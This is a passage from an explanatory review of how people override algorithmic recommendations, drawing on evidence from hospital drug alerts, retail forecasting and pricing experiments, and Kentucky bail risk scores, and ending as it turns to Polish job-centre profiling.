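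Rules that drew a higher share of irritated comments from doctors were more likely to be faulty, but how often doctors commented on a rule did not indicate whether it was faulty. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by the share of comments containing irritated words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty, compared with about 12 in a random selection. The hospital began sending all new comments to the responsible team every day, with the irritated ones highlighted.

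*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes this routine at the Boston group and at a health system in Nashville. Staff read the comments each working day and often check the patient's chart. In one case, an anaesthetist's note that a patient had "already received beta blocker" led staff to another rule that left out carvedilol. Correcting it cut that alert's firings by 97 per cent. A user at a small hospital explained that an alert about assigning patients to a team made no sense there because the hospital had no such teams, and the informatics staff turned it off at that site.

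In a sample of feedback that the researchers classified, about a fifth of the comments reported that an alert had fired wrongly, and 14 per cent reported that it had reached the wrong person. Some practitioners in Samal and colleagues' blood pressure trial likewise wrote that another doctor was responsible for the decision. Such faults can occur without an error in the alert's logic. For example, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that fires when doctors start reviewing a new patient's medicines before the pharmacist has finished.

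Doctors in Boston and Nashville left comments on little more than 1 per cent of alerts, so most of them evidently felt free not to comment. The Saudi requirement produced millions of reasons but very little information. The hospitals differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but optional comments look much more useful for repairing alerts, if somebody reads them, than compulsory reasons that go unread. Reading them takes staff, and the Boston team includes two doctors, four application coordinators and two data scientists. Language models could reduce the reading, and *Why do users override alerts?* describes using one to summarise override comments.

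This method suits fixed rules better than predictive models. A doctor who writes that the potassium level is 4.3 has shown that an alert about low potassium is wrong. But if a model puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 30 per cent, a doctor's comment that the patient isn't septic doesn't show that the model is wrong, because seven in ten such patients wouldn't be septic even if the model were accurate. Checking its accuracy means comparing its predictions with what happened to many patients. Comments could still show that users need more explanation, or expose faulty data, since models use the same records as rules do. When users complained about a set of rule-based sepsis alerts, Rubins's team added the risk factors and test results behind each one. The alerts fired just as often, but clinicians seemed to find them better. The routine that Rubins and colleagues describe did not cover predictive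 models or drug warnings, because neither system had yet built an equivalent way to collect feedback on them.

Comments also can't reveal a rule that fails to fire, because there is no alert to comment on.

### A near hard stop for warfarin

Override logs have no control group. A doctor who cancels an order after an alert may have been about to cancel it anyway, and one who avoids a drug combination because she expects an alert leaves no record. Staff who run these systems may not know whether the alerts work. *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* reports that, of the 17 people at Australian hospitals who answered a question about how effective their alerts were, eight gave negative answers, two gave positive ones, and none offered evidence.

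Studies that compare prescribing with and without alerts are more encouraging. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 of them and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58. Improvement was less common in randomised trials (8 of 13) than in the other studies (50 of 56), most of which compared periods before and after an alert began. Few of the 69 studies measured what happened to patients.

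One of those trials tested what happens when overriding becomes much harder. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) summarises the experiment, which Strom and colleagues published in 2010. It concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together can cause serious bleeding. Strom called the pair "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial.

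The researchers randomised nearly 2,000 junior doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals. In the intervention group, the software blocked any order that would combine the drugs. A clinician could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as pharmacists already did, and the software silently recorded when it would have blocked an order.

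| | Near hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 985 | 986 |
| Alerts shown, or recorded silently | 194 | 148 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |

The block clearly changed what clinicians did. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate its advantage, because a pharmacist's call could have come later. The effect declined after the first three months, although the groups still differed at the end.

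But four patients in the intervention group did not get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection did not receive it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. None were harmed, but the hospital's ethics board nevertheless ended the trial after six of its planned seven months. The board had initially been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether a control group was ethical, but it then approved the trial with monthly monitoring.

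Four of 52 patients is one in 13, a high rate for a safety measure. The trial's main outcome measure could not have revealed the problem, because a clinician who gave up on an antibiotic that her patient urgently needed would count as a success, just like one who dropped a dangerous order. Similarly, in the Sydney forecasting experiment, a ban on small changes also discouraged useful ones.

No one knows whether the block did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar point out that to find out, somebody would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs and see how many bled. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both drugs after the trial. Overriding was sometimes right even for this well-established interaction, as with some patients who have HIV.

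Later reviews have not settled when hard stops are worthwhile. According to TechTarget, a review led by Powers found only one study that directly compared the effects of hard and soft stops on the delivery of care, and none that compared their effects on adverse events. Clinicians who disliked hard stops found ways around them, while one study attributed good acceptance of its hard stop to how rarely it appeared. For drug alerts in general, AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government, found moderately strong evidence that alerting systems reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent harm to patients. Few studies measured both the benefits and the unintended effects in the same hospital.

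## Override records and field experiments in retail and supply chains

When a company overrides a sales forecast, it can wait a few weeks and then compare the software's forecast and the planner's with actual sales to see how far off each was. Hospital overrides, by contrast, need a pharmacist or doctor to judge whether they were sound.

The software's forecast is usually a default in the strict sense. At the start of each week or month, the software projects future sales from past sales. Staff from forecasting, sales, marketing and production then meet, change the figures they disagree with, and let the rest stand. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected 66,068 forecasts from four British-based companies that work this way.

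| Company | Forecasts | Changed by planners |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 5,165 | 63% |
| Food | 2,360 | 92% |
| Household products | 2,803 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group | 12,400 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group | 43,340 | 8% |

The food company is the one that adjusted 91 per cent of its forecasts, by a slightly different count. Making the software's forecast the default reduced needless changes in Goodwin's laboratory experiment, but planners here changed most of the defaults they reviewed.

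The retailer's staff kept the default forecasts much more often, perhaps because four people had more than 26,000 forecasts to check each week. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in such meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early and accept the later ones with little scrutiny. Both observations fit the earlier evidence that people are more likely to keep defaults when they are short of time.

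Planners may not notice how little they use the default. Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, followed a pharmaceutical company for fifteen years. At the start, its managers believed they used their forecasting system extensively, but most of their forecasts came from overriding it.

### Which changes improved the forecast

Fildes and colleagues compared each change with actual sales.

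| | Manufacturers: raised | Manufacturers: lowered | Retailer: raised | Retailer: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, too small | 34% | 47% | 17% | 46% |
| Right direction, too large | 32% | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| Wrong direction | 34% | 28% | 51% | 21% |
| Average error, before and after the change | 29% → 40% | 47% → 27% | 32% → 65% | 41% → 29% |
| Median error, before and after the change | 20% → 18% | 21% → 16% | 21% → 43% | 25% → 21% |

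A change in the wrong direction always increases a forecast's error, while a change in the right direction reduces it unless it overshoots too far. The published medians for each group imply that about half of the manufacturers' upward changes and at least 59 per cent of their downward changes improved the forecast. At the retailer, no more than a third of upward changes did.

Other records give similar rates. SAS's *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change* (2020) reports a case study in which 51.3 per cent of changes based on market intelligence improved accuracy, and fewer than 45 per cent of the smallest changes did. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved forecasts for just over half of products. They found little evidence that planners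 made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

These shares don't measure how much each change helped or hurt. When the manufacturers raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose by more than ten percentage points, so a minority of very bad increases outweighed many modest improvements. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism about promotions and price cuts. The error measure may exaggerate the difference between raising and lowering a forecast. If a company sells 100 crates, a forecast of 300 is 200 per cent too high, but no forecast can be more than 100 per cent too low.

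Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the manufacturers had banned upward changes, their adjustments would have cut the average error by over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. The larger figure appears to be the average for downward changes alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, the gain under the ban would have been about nine points. That is still large, but the ban would also have blocked the increases a company needs before a promotion.

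At the manufacturers, 74 per cent of the larger upward changes were in the right direction, compared with 55 per cent of the smaller ones. For downward changes the figures were 79 and 63 per cent. Yet when Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smaller half of all changes in a later batch of data, the manufacturers' average error rose from 42.5 to 45.1 per cent for upward changes and from 29.8 to 36.0 per cent for downward ones. The calculation also assumes that planners barred from making small changes would make none, whereas the Sydney students often made larger ones instead.

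Planners also left some forecasts unchanged that they should have corrected. Where the manufacturers kept the software's figure, its median error was only 13.6 per cent, so they were usually right to keep it. But the average error was 60.5 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for a forecast that simply repeats the previous month's sales. The average was evidently raised by a few badly wrong forecasts that nobody had challenged in the meetings.

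### Forecasts with another purpose

The retailer's planners look inaccurate in the table because their upward changes doubled the average error. But Fildes and Goodwin found that many of these "forecasts" were decisions about how much stock to hold. A planner who expected to sell 500 units might enter 550 to avoid running out.

Such a change can reduce accuracy and still raise profit. Suppose the lemonade planner expects demand for 1,200 crates, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100. If each crate she is short costs the wholesaler £6 in lost profit and each one left over costs £1, she should order enough to meet demand six times out of seven, which is about 1,307 crates. Someone who scored her order as a forecast would count the extra 107 crates as an error.

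Fildes and Goodwin still criticise the retailer because it had never worked out what risk of running out of stock was acceptable, and because other managers could mistake the inflated figures for expected sales.

Planners may also adjust forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. Fildes and Goodwin's 2021 study describes operations departments that overestimate demand to avoid shortages, and forecasts set low so that sales staff earn rewards for beating them. Fildes and colleagues cite an earlier study of a multinational in which 92 per cent of forecasters thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts.

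Fear of blame could lead planners to override forecasts more often or less often. A planner who expects to be blamed only for large mistakes might adjust every alarming forecast towards a safer number. Most of these overrides could make the forecast slightly worse, yet her average error would fall if a few of them prevented very large errors. Another planner might leave a forecast she distrusts unchanged because she can blame the software if it is wrong. Researchers can't tell from forecast errors alone which motive was at work.

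Three of the four systems let planners explain their changes, but planners did so only sporadically, and they couldn't use their notes to explain past changes.

### Stores that ignored the overrides

Comparing forecasts with sales is also less informative when a decision affects what a company can sell. If a shop removes a product, nobody learns how well it would have sold there. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) addresses this by studying an American car-parts retailer that followed its buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others.

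A retailer's software flagged poorly performing products for removal from particular stores. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products. In a 12-month experiment involving more than 30,000 products, the retailer ignored the buyers' overrides in a random selection of stores and removed the products anyway.

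Following the buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. The overrides lost money on mature and declining products, which made up most of the retailer's range, but raised profitability by more than 23 per cent on products that were new to the market. The software had little sales history for these new products, while buyers could ask suppliers how they were selling. Manufacturers that supply car dealers see early demand before a parts shop does, because dealers handle most replacements during the warranty period.

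The retailer changed only whether overrides took effect, so the experiment measures their combined value, not the effect of making them harder to make. Requiring reasons only for overrides on older products would at least put the burden where overrides did harm.

### Overriding an input

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) describes a later field experiment, also at a spare-parts chain, in which merchants could change the demand forecast that fed an inventory algorithm. Letting them do so raised profitability by 4.92 per cent compared with full automation.

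The results may differ because these merchants corrected an input, and the algorithm still calculated how much stock each shop should hold. The buyers in the earlier experiment replaced the final decision, and only for products the software had already rated as poor. The experiments also differ in other ways, and neither directly compared the two kinds of override.

In their *Web Appendix* to the paper, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele test whether the merchants knew something that the algorithm didn't. Let *ε* be the algorithm's error and *η* the merchant's change. The variance of the error after the change is

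var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2cov(*ε*, *η*).

Haphazard changes to forecasts add their own variance, var(*η*), to the variance of the errors. A merchant's changes reduce that variance only if they offset the algorithm's errors strongly enough for the covariance between the two to be below −½var(*η*). In the experiment, var(*η*) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the variance of the errors fell by about 1,768. The merchants' average change was only 0.32 units, so they did not succeed by simply raising or lowering every forecast. This is stronger evidence of useful private knowledge than Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found in their six datasets.

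The benefit depended on which products the merchants changed. The next table groups established products by their gross profit in the previous year.

| Established products | Higher-earning half | Lower-earning half |
|---|---|---|
| Share that merchants overrode | 82% | 79% |
| Average size of the change | 17% | 13% |
| Effect on squared forecast error | Down 0.55 | Up 0.53 |
| Effect on profit | Increase | No clear change |

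Merchants overrode the two halves at almost the same rate, so a count of overrides would hardly distinguish them. Average forecast error would also hide the difference, because error rose in one half and fell in the other, leaving the average almost unchanged (2.26 without the merchants and 2.25 with them). Profit rose because the merchants' better forecasts were for the products that earned the most. The error figures for each half are imprecise, but the difference between the halves is statistically significant.

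Across the whole range, the top 30 per cent of products by earnings accounted for slightly more than the entire gain, because overrides lost money on some of the lower-earning products. The company could therefore limit overrides to its highest-earning products and save its merchants a great deal of work. However, the researchers identified these groups after the experiment, so the company would need to test the rule first.

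### Blocking the overrides that look worst

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a discount for every product in each country, and that price takes effect unless a manager overrides it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024) that managers overrode only about 7 per cent of daily prices. The managers followed fashion trends that the algorithm might miss, but they could only lower prices and had to set the same discount for all countries.

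For each override, the researchers predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's, and ranked the overrides by the difference. In a first experiment, they blocked a random selection of the worse-ranked half for 15 days. In a second experiment, which lasted 13 days, they blocked overrides of every quality in the treatment group.

| Effect on products with an override | Price | Revenue | Profit |
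|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking overrides from the worse-ranked half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Blocking overrides of every quality | +14% | −38% | No clear change |

In the second experiment, blocking the better-ranked half of overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse-ranked half seems to have increased it, though that increase could be due to chance. A uniform ban therefore blocked good overrides along with bad ones. The 237 per cent figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the starting profit was small, as some products in the first experiment would have made a loss at the managers' prices. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount, since a coat that doesn't sell at the higher price may need a deeper cut later.

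The ranking uses the algorithm's own demand forecast, which is a weakness if the aim is to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Suppose the algorithm forecasts strong sales of a coat at full price, but a manager knows that the style has gone out of fashion. The same forecast will make her discount look unprofitable, so the filter may block it. Filtering did better on average, but it could still block useful discounts like hers.

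The managers in the first experiment didn't know that the company was blocking their prices, so Huelden and colleagues could measure the value of the overrides without the managers changing their behaviour. If Zalando announced the rule, managers might stop looking for errors or learn which discounts get past it.

### Changing what managers see

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, tried to make its managers less inclined to override software recommendations. During clearance sales, the software recommended prices to maximise revenue, and the manager for each country could accept or change them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that in the winter 2010 sale, managers of Zara's own stores followed 61.0 per cent of recommendations and franchise managers followed 46.4 per cent.

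The software often advised leaving a price alone, and managers cut it anyway. This fitted their earlier rule of cutting prices whenever stock looked likely to outlast the sale. They also liked to merge groups of garments into a single price category. Each category needed a new decision every week, so an override that merged categories could save effort overall. When a product group had one more category than usual, managers of Zara's own stores were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override, while franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely.

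Zara made two changes to the screen, neither of which made overriding harder. In 2011 it began to show revenue to date as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. This had no detectable effect on how often managers followed the advice. In 2012 it added the same manager's figure from the same point in the previous year. The rate at which franchise managers followed the advice then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the rate for managers of Zara's own stores.

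Zara introduced both changes everywhere at once, so there was no randomised control group. The comparison managers saw the new screens too, and some had helped to design them. Franchise managers who had followed the advice least increased their adherence rate by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7. Part of that pattern may be chance, because unusually high and low rates tend to move back towards the average, but that wouldn't explain the overall rise.

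Revenue was also generally higher in the winter 2013 sale than in 2010. Better pricing may be part of the reason, since the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent in an earlier pilot. But collections and economic conditions had also changed, and the figures don't show how many of the abandoned overrides would have helped.

There is less field evidence on the order of advice. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modelled each salesperson's past pricing at an aluminium retailer. After setting a price, salespeople could see their own model's price and adjust theirs, which raised profit on those quotes by 11 per cent compared with a control condition. This shows that advice can help people who already have a price in mind, but not whether seeing the model's price first would have been better or worse.

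## Natural experiments in bail courts and public agencies

A state can hardly ignore its judges' overrides at random, as a retailer can with its buyers' overrides in a random selection of stores. Researchers therefore look for a change in the law, or an accident of procedure, that affects some cases but not similar ones. A bail law that Kentucky passed in 2011 is an unusually good example.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. Money bail is supposed to bring people back to court and protect the public, but defendants who can't pay stay in jail without a conviction. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who could not pay $7,500 bail in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial.

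Kentucky judges usually decide bail by phone. Within 24 hours of booking, a court officer describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decides in a few minutes. In 2011 the officer also had a risk score from twelve yes-or-no questions. Having another case pending added seven points, for example, and lacking a verified local address added two. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the number of points.

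The new law took effect in June 2011. It required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and made release without money bail the presumptive default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants. Judges who departed from the default had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

This was a recommendation with a required reason, and the reason took little effort to give. It was not a default in the strict sense, because the judge had to decide every case and no defendant was released without her decision. The statute also left her some room to disagree with the score. The 2011 text in Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options* requires release when a defendant "poses low risk of flight" and meets similar conditions, and a judge could decide for herself whether a defendant met them.

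### Two estimates of the effect

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The state calculated the scores the same way throughout that period. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences because their disappearance from the jails would have changed the mix of cases.

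Albright first uses a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with the change among high-risk defendants, who didn't. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31 per cent of the first group. Afterwards that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of roughly half. This comparison is valid only if the two groups' shares would have moved in parallel without the law. They did so before it took effect, but Albright had less than three months of earlier data to check.

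The second method looks only at defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points got the recommendation and those with 14 didn't, although their predicted risks were nearly the same. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below the line than just above it. That gap also reflects the labels judges heard, "moderate" or "high", and the fact that defendants just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points. Since judges waived money bail for only 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points, this is an increase of about 40 per cent.

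### Separating the recommendation from the risk level

Both estimates could still be too high. If some judges ignored the risk level while it was optional, the law gave them a new prediction as well as a new recommendation, and the estimates would include the effects of both.

Albright used the other cutoff, between low and moderate risk, to work out how often that happened. The risk label changes at that cutoff too, but the recommendation stays the same.

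| Extra chance of no money bail just below the line | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Low–moderate line (only the label differs) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate–high line (after the law, the recommendation differs too) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

After the law, every judge heard the label, and its effect at the lower line was 9.9 points. Before the law, the effect was 7.9 points, or 80 per cent as large. If judges who hadn't been using the labels would have reacted to them like those who had, judges were using them in about 80 per cent of cases before the law.

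The law therefore introduced the label in the other 20 per cent. Let *L* be the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". The effect of the recommendation alone is then

*R* = 6.2 − 0.2*L*.

The 6.5-point gap before the law is 80 per cent of *L* plus the effect of the extra felony convictions, which presumably didn't make judges more lenient. So *L* is at most 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1 points, and *R* lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Albright derives from this range an increase of 30 to 40 per cent for marginal cases.

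The range is more uncertain than it looks because it treats the table's estimates as exact. The 80 per cent figure depends on the difference between 7.9 and 9.9, which could easily be due to chance. If judges had used the labels in only half of cases, the same calculation would give a lower limit of about zero. Albright's figure has also fallen as she has refined the analysis. An earlier draft, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), gave 50 per cent for marginal cases.

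A simpler check is to look at defendants who had no risk factors and faced only a misdemeanour charge. Judges learned almost nothing from hearing that these defendants were low risk. They were already waiving money bail for 66 per cent of them before the law, which raised the share by about 15 percentage points. That increase is hard to attribute to new information about risk.

### Who gets blamed for a bad release

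Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. A judge's mistake is visible when someone she releases commits a crime, but not when she keeps someone in jail who would have behaved well, so a judge who worries about her reputation will be too harsh. Albright told McKay that once the legislature has recommended release, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

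In this model, the judge compares two expected losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct if released, and that the judge would suffer a loss of 10 from the blame if that happened. Her expected loss from waiving money bail is 2. If she sets money bail, there is a 50 per cent chance that he can't pay and stays in jail, which she counts as a loss of 3, so her expected loss is 1.5 and she sets bail. If the recommendation shifts enough of the blame to reduce her loss from 10 to 7, her expected loss from waiving bail falls to 1.4, and she waives it, although her estimate of the risk hasn't changed. This is close to the theory of McLaughlin and Spiess, in which decision-makers suffer a greater loss from mistakes made against advice than from other mistakes.

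Albright found that judges became more lenient with low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same with high-risk ones. The model predicts this pattern if recommendations reduce blame. If recommendations mattered only because they carry information, judges who already knew the risk level should not have changed their decisions.

This is good evidence against the information theory, but it doesn't establish that blame explains the effect. The law introduced the recommendation and the required reason on the same day and for the same defendants. A judge who found it tiresome or awkward to explain herself, or who thought judges should do what the legislature asks, would also have become more lenient with those defendants. One version of Albright's abstract attributes the effect more loosely to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which also covers the effort or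 awkwardness of giving a reason.

The size of the effect at different scores may help a little in telling the two explanations apart. Protection from blame should matter most to judges when a defendant is likely to cause trouble, whereas having to give a reason is the same small nuisance in every case. The share without money bail rose by 14.8 points among defendants with a score of 0 and by 10.1 points among those with a score of 13, which seems to fit the nuisance explanation better. But judges were much more evenly divided about defendants with a score of 0 (60 per cent had no money bail before the law, compared with 18 per cent of those with a score of 13), so a weaker influence could have changed more decisions in that group.

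The direct evidence for the role of blame is anecdotal. Albright cites reports that New York judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, people called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. A sharper test would compare judges who face an election soon with judges who don't. Elected judges sentence more harshly as an election approaches, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), so a recommendation that reduces their blame should influence them most then.

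Other natural experiments suggest that official recommendations themselves influence decisions. Albright describes a study by Bushway and colleagues of sentencing guidelines that officials had miscalculated. Judges gave longer sentences when the recommended sentence was too high and shorter ones when it was too low. This is over-reliance, since the errors contained no information about the offender. A study by Hausman, which Albright also cites, found that the US immigration service released half as many detainees after its risk tool stopped recommending release. However, the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the recommendations may not account for the whole drop.

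### A strong default that most judges overruled

Stevenson and Doleac present the same Kentucky law as a disappointment. The law made waiving money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but the median judge waived it for only 37 per cent of them. Some judges waived it for more than 70 per cent of these defendants and others for almost none.

The two findings are compatible because a default can change many decisions even when judges usually overrule it. Of every 100 low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, judges waived money bail for 31 before the law and, on Albright's larger estimate, for about 46 afterwards. The default changed 15 decisions, which increased waivers by about half, but judges still overruled it 54 times. Stevenson and Doleac's median judge overruled it more often than this average, perhaps because they count judges instead of cases and select cases differently.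 The high override rate mostly reflects how far the legislature's recommendation was from what judges had been doing. Albright calculates that a recommendation in line with their existing habits would have covered only defendants with fewer than 4 points, not everyone with fewer than 14.

The law had even less effect on how many defendants were jailed before trial. Stevenson and Doleac report that the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63 to 67 per cent, although it would have reached 100 per cent if judges had always followed the default. Presumably many defendants had already been paying bail and going home, so the new leniency saved them money without changing whether they were released.

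The change also did not last. Within a couple of years the release rate was lower than before the reform. Citing Stevenson's research, The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of this gain was gone by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Albright's data end in June 2013, so her average comes from the years when the law had more effect. Kentucky also replaced its scoring tool in July 2013, so it is uncertain how much of the later decline came from judges abandoning the default.

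The results were worse still in Virginia, which in 2002 adopted a tool to identify the quarter of non-violent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could give them probation or another lighter sentence instead of prison or jail. Judges did this for 34 per cent of eligible offenders before the tool and 33 per cent after it. By contrast, jail populations fell steeply in New Jersey after a reform that included a risk tool. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's judges depend on a governor for their jobs, and that both governors of the period supported the reform, whereas Kentucky's judges depend on voters and Virginia's on the legislature. New Jersey changed a great deal besides the tool, so the comparison is only weak evidence that a recommendation works better when judges' jobs don't depend on people who dislike it.

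According to The Intercept, a 2019 study found that Kentucky judges overruled the default for moderate-risk defendants, and set cash bail, more often when the defendant was Black than when he was white. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal's online edition, suggests that the scores may be right and that judges introduce bias by overriding them. It recommends regular training for judges.

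A default can widen a racial gap even if every judge treats defendants of different races alike. If the judges who follow it most often work in mostly white counties, white defendants benefit more. Training individual judges to be even-handed would not fix that. A difference in override rates also doesn't show which overrides were mistakes, because that depends on what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

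### How good judges' overrides are

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate this. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. As in Kentucky, the recommendation affects judges' decisions, since release rates drop sharply at the score where it switches to "detain". But judges often override it, both to release defendants and to detain them.

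A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees with it about who is risky, or because she agrees about that but prefers to release more or fewer people. To measure only the disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, the comparison is with the 700 who have the lowest risk scores. The judge does better than the algorithm if fewer of her 700 miss court or get arrested again.

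The judge detained some of the 700 defendants whom the algorithm would release, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. In an invented example, one judge releases 80 per cent of defendants below a certain score, and 12 per cent of those released misbehave. A more lenient judge releases 90 per cent, and 13 per cent misbehave. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100 per cent suggests that about 14 per cent would misbehave if judges released everyone below that score. The researchers repeated this for many cut-off scores to match the release rates of different judges.

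On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override.

These results depend on extending the line correctly. They held up when the researchers drew the line in other ways, when they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for the rest, and when they defined misconduct differently, such as by counting only new violent crimes. A remaining weakness is that judges may have had aims the researchers didn't count. Such aims would be improper in that city, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but an override in a hospital or a warehouse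 may serve several legitimate purposes.

The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, at similar scores and for similar-looking defendants. They did not differ noticeably in demographics, political affiliation, experience or leniency, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They stood out for their use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They became much more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

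### A single override cost for every judge

Since the average override did harm, making all overrides harder would probably have reduced misconduct in that city, but it would also have hindered the judges whose overrides helped. In the invented example below, ten judges each make a hundred overrides. Nine of them each make four more harmful overrides than helpful ones, while the tenth makes twelve more helpful than harmful.

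| Net good decisions, compared with always following the algorithm | Nine weaker judges | One stronger judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free overriding | −36 | +12 | −24 |
| A cost that halves everyone's overrides | −18 | +6 | −12 |
| The same cost, with the stronger judge exempt | −18 | +12 | −6 |
| No overriding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the stronger judge may override | 0 | +12 | +12 |

Placing the same burden on every override improves results, but banning overrides improves them more. A burden that reduces overrides at random is a poor substitute for knowing which judges' overrides to trust. It would work better than the table shows if it mainly deterred careless overrides, as Goodwin's reason list seems to have done, and worse if the stronger judge gave up overrides more easily than the others. Stronger and weaker judges evidently both believed in their overrides, since they made them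 about equally often, so there is little reason to expect the weaker ones to give them up first.

A burden could also discourage the good judge from looking, as in the checking model. Finding out that a defendant needs addiction treatment takes more effort than noticing an out-of-state address.

Letting only the best judges depart from the recommendation is difficult in practice. A court would need thousands of cases and fairly demanding statistics to tell a good judge from a lucky one. Defendants might also object, with some justification, if their judge's power to depart from the recommendation depended on a performance ranking. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule for human oversight suits every group of decision-makers. They suggest teaching weaker judges to concentrate on the factors that stronger ones use.

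A required reason could support that kind of teaching if judges had to state what they knew that the score left out. Their answers would at least separate "needs psychiatric care" from "lives out of state", and the court could check over time which kinds of reason went with good decisions. Kentucky's rule accepted answers like "flight risk", which only restates the judge's conclusion, just as the Saudi menu entry "physician approved override" restates the physician's. Nobody seems to have tested such a requirement with judges.

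### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Unlike Kentucky's judges, who overruled a default most of the time, officials in Polish job centres rarely did. From 2014, job centres had to sort every unemployed person into one of three categories, which determined what help they could get. People in the third category, whom the system rated as furthest from finding work, qualified for very little.

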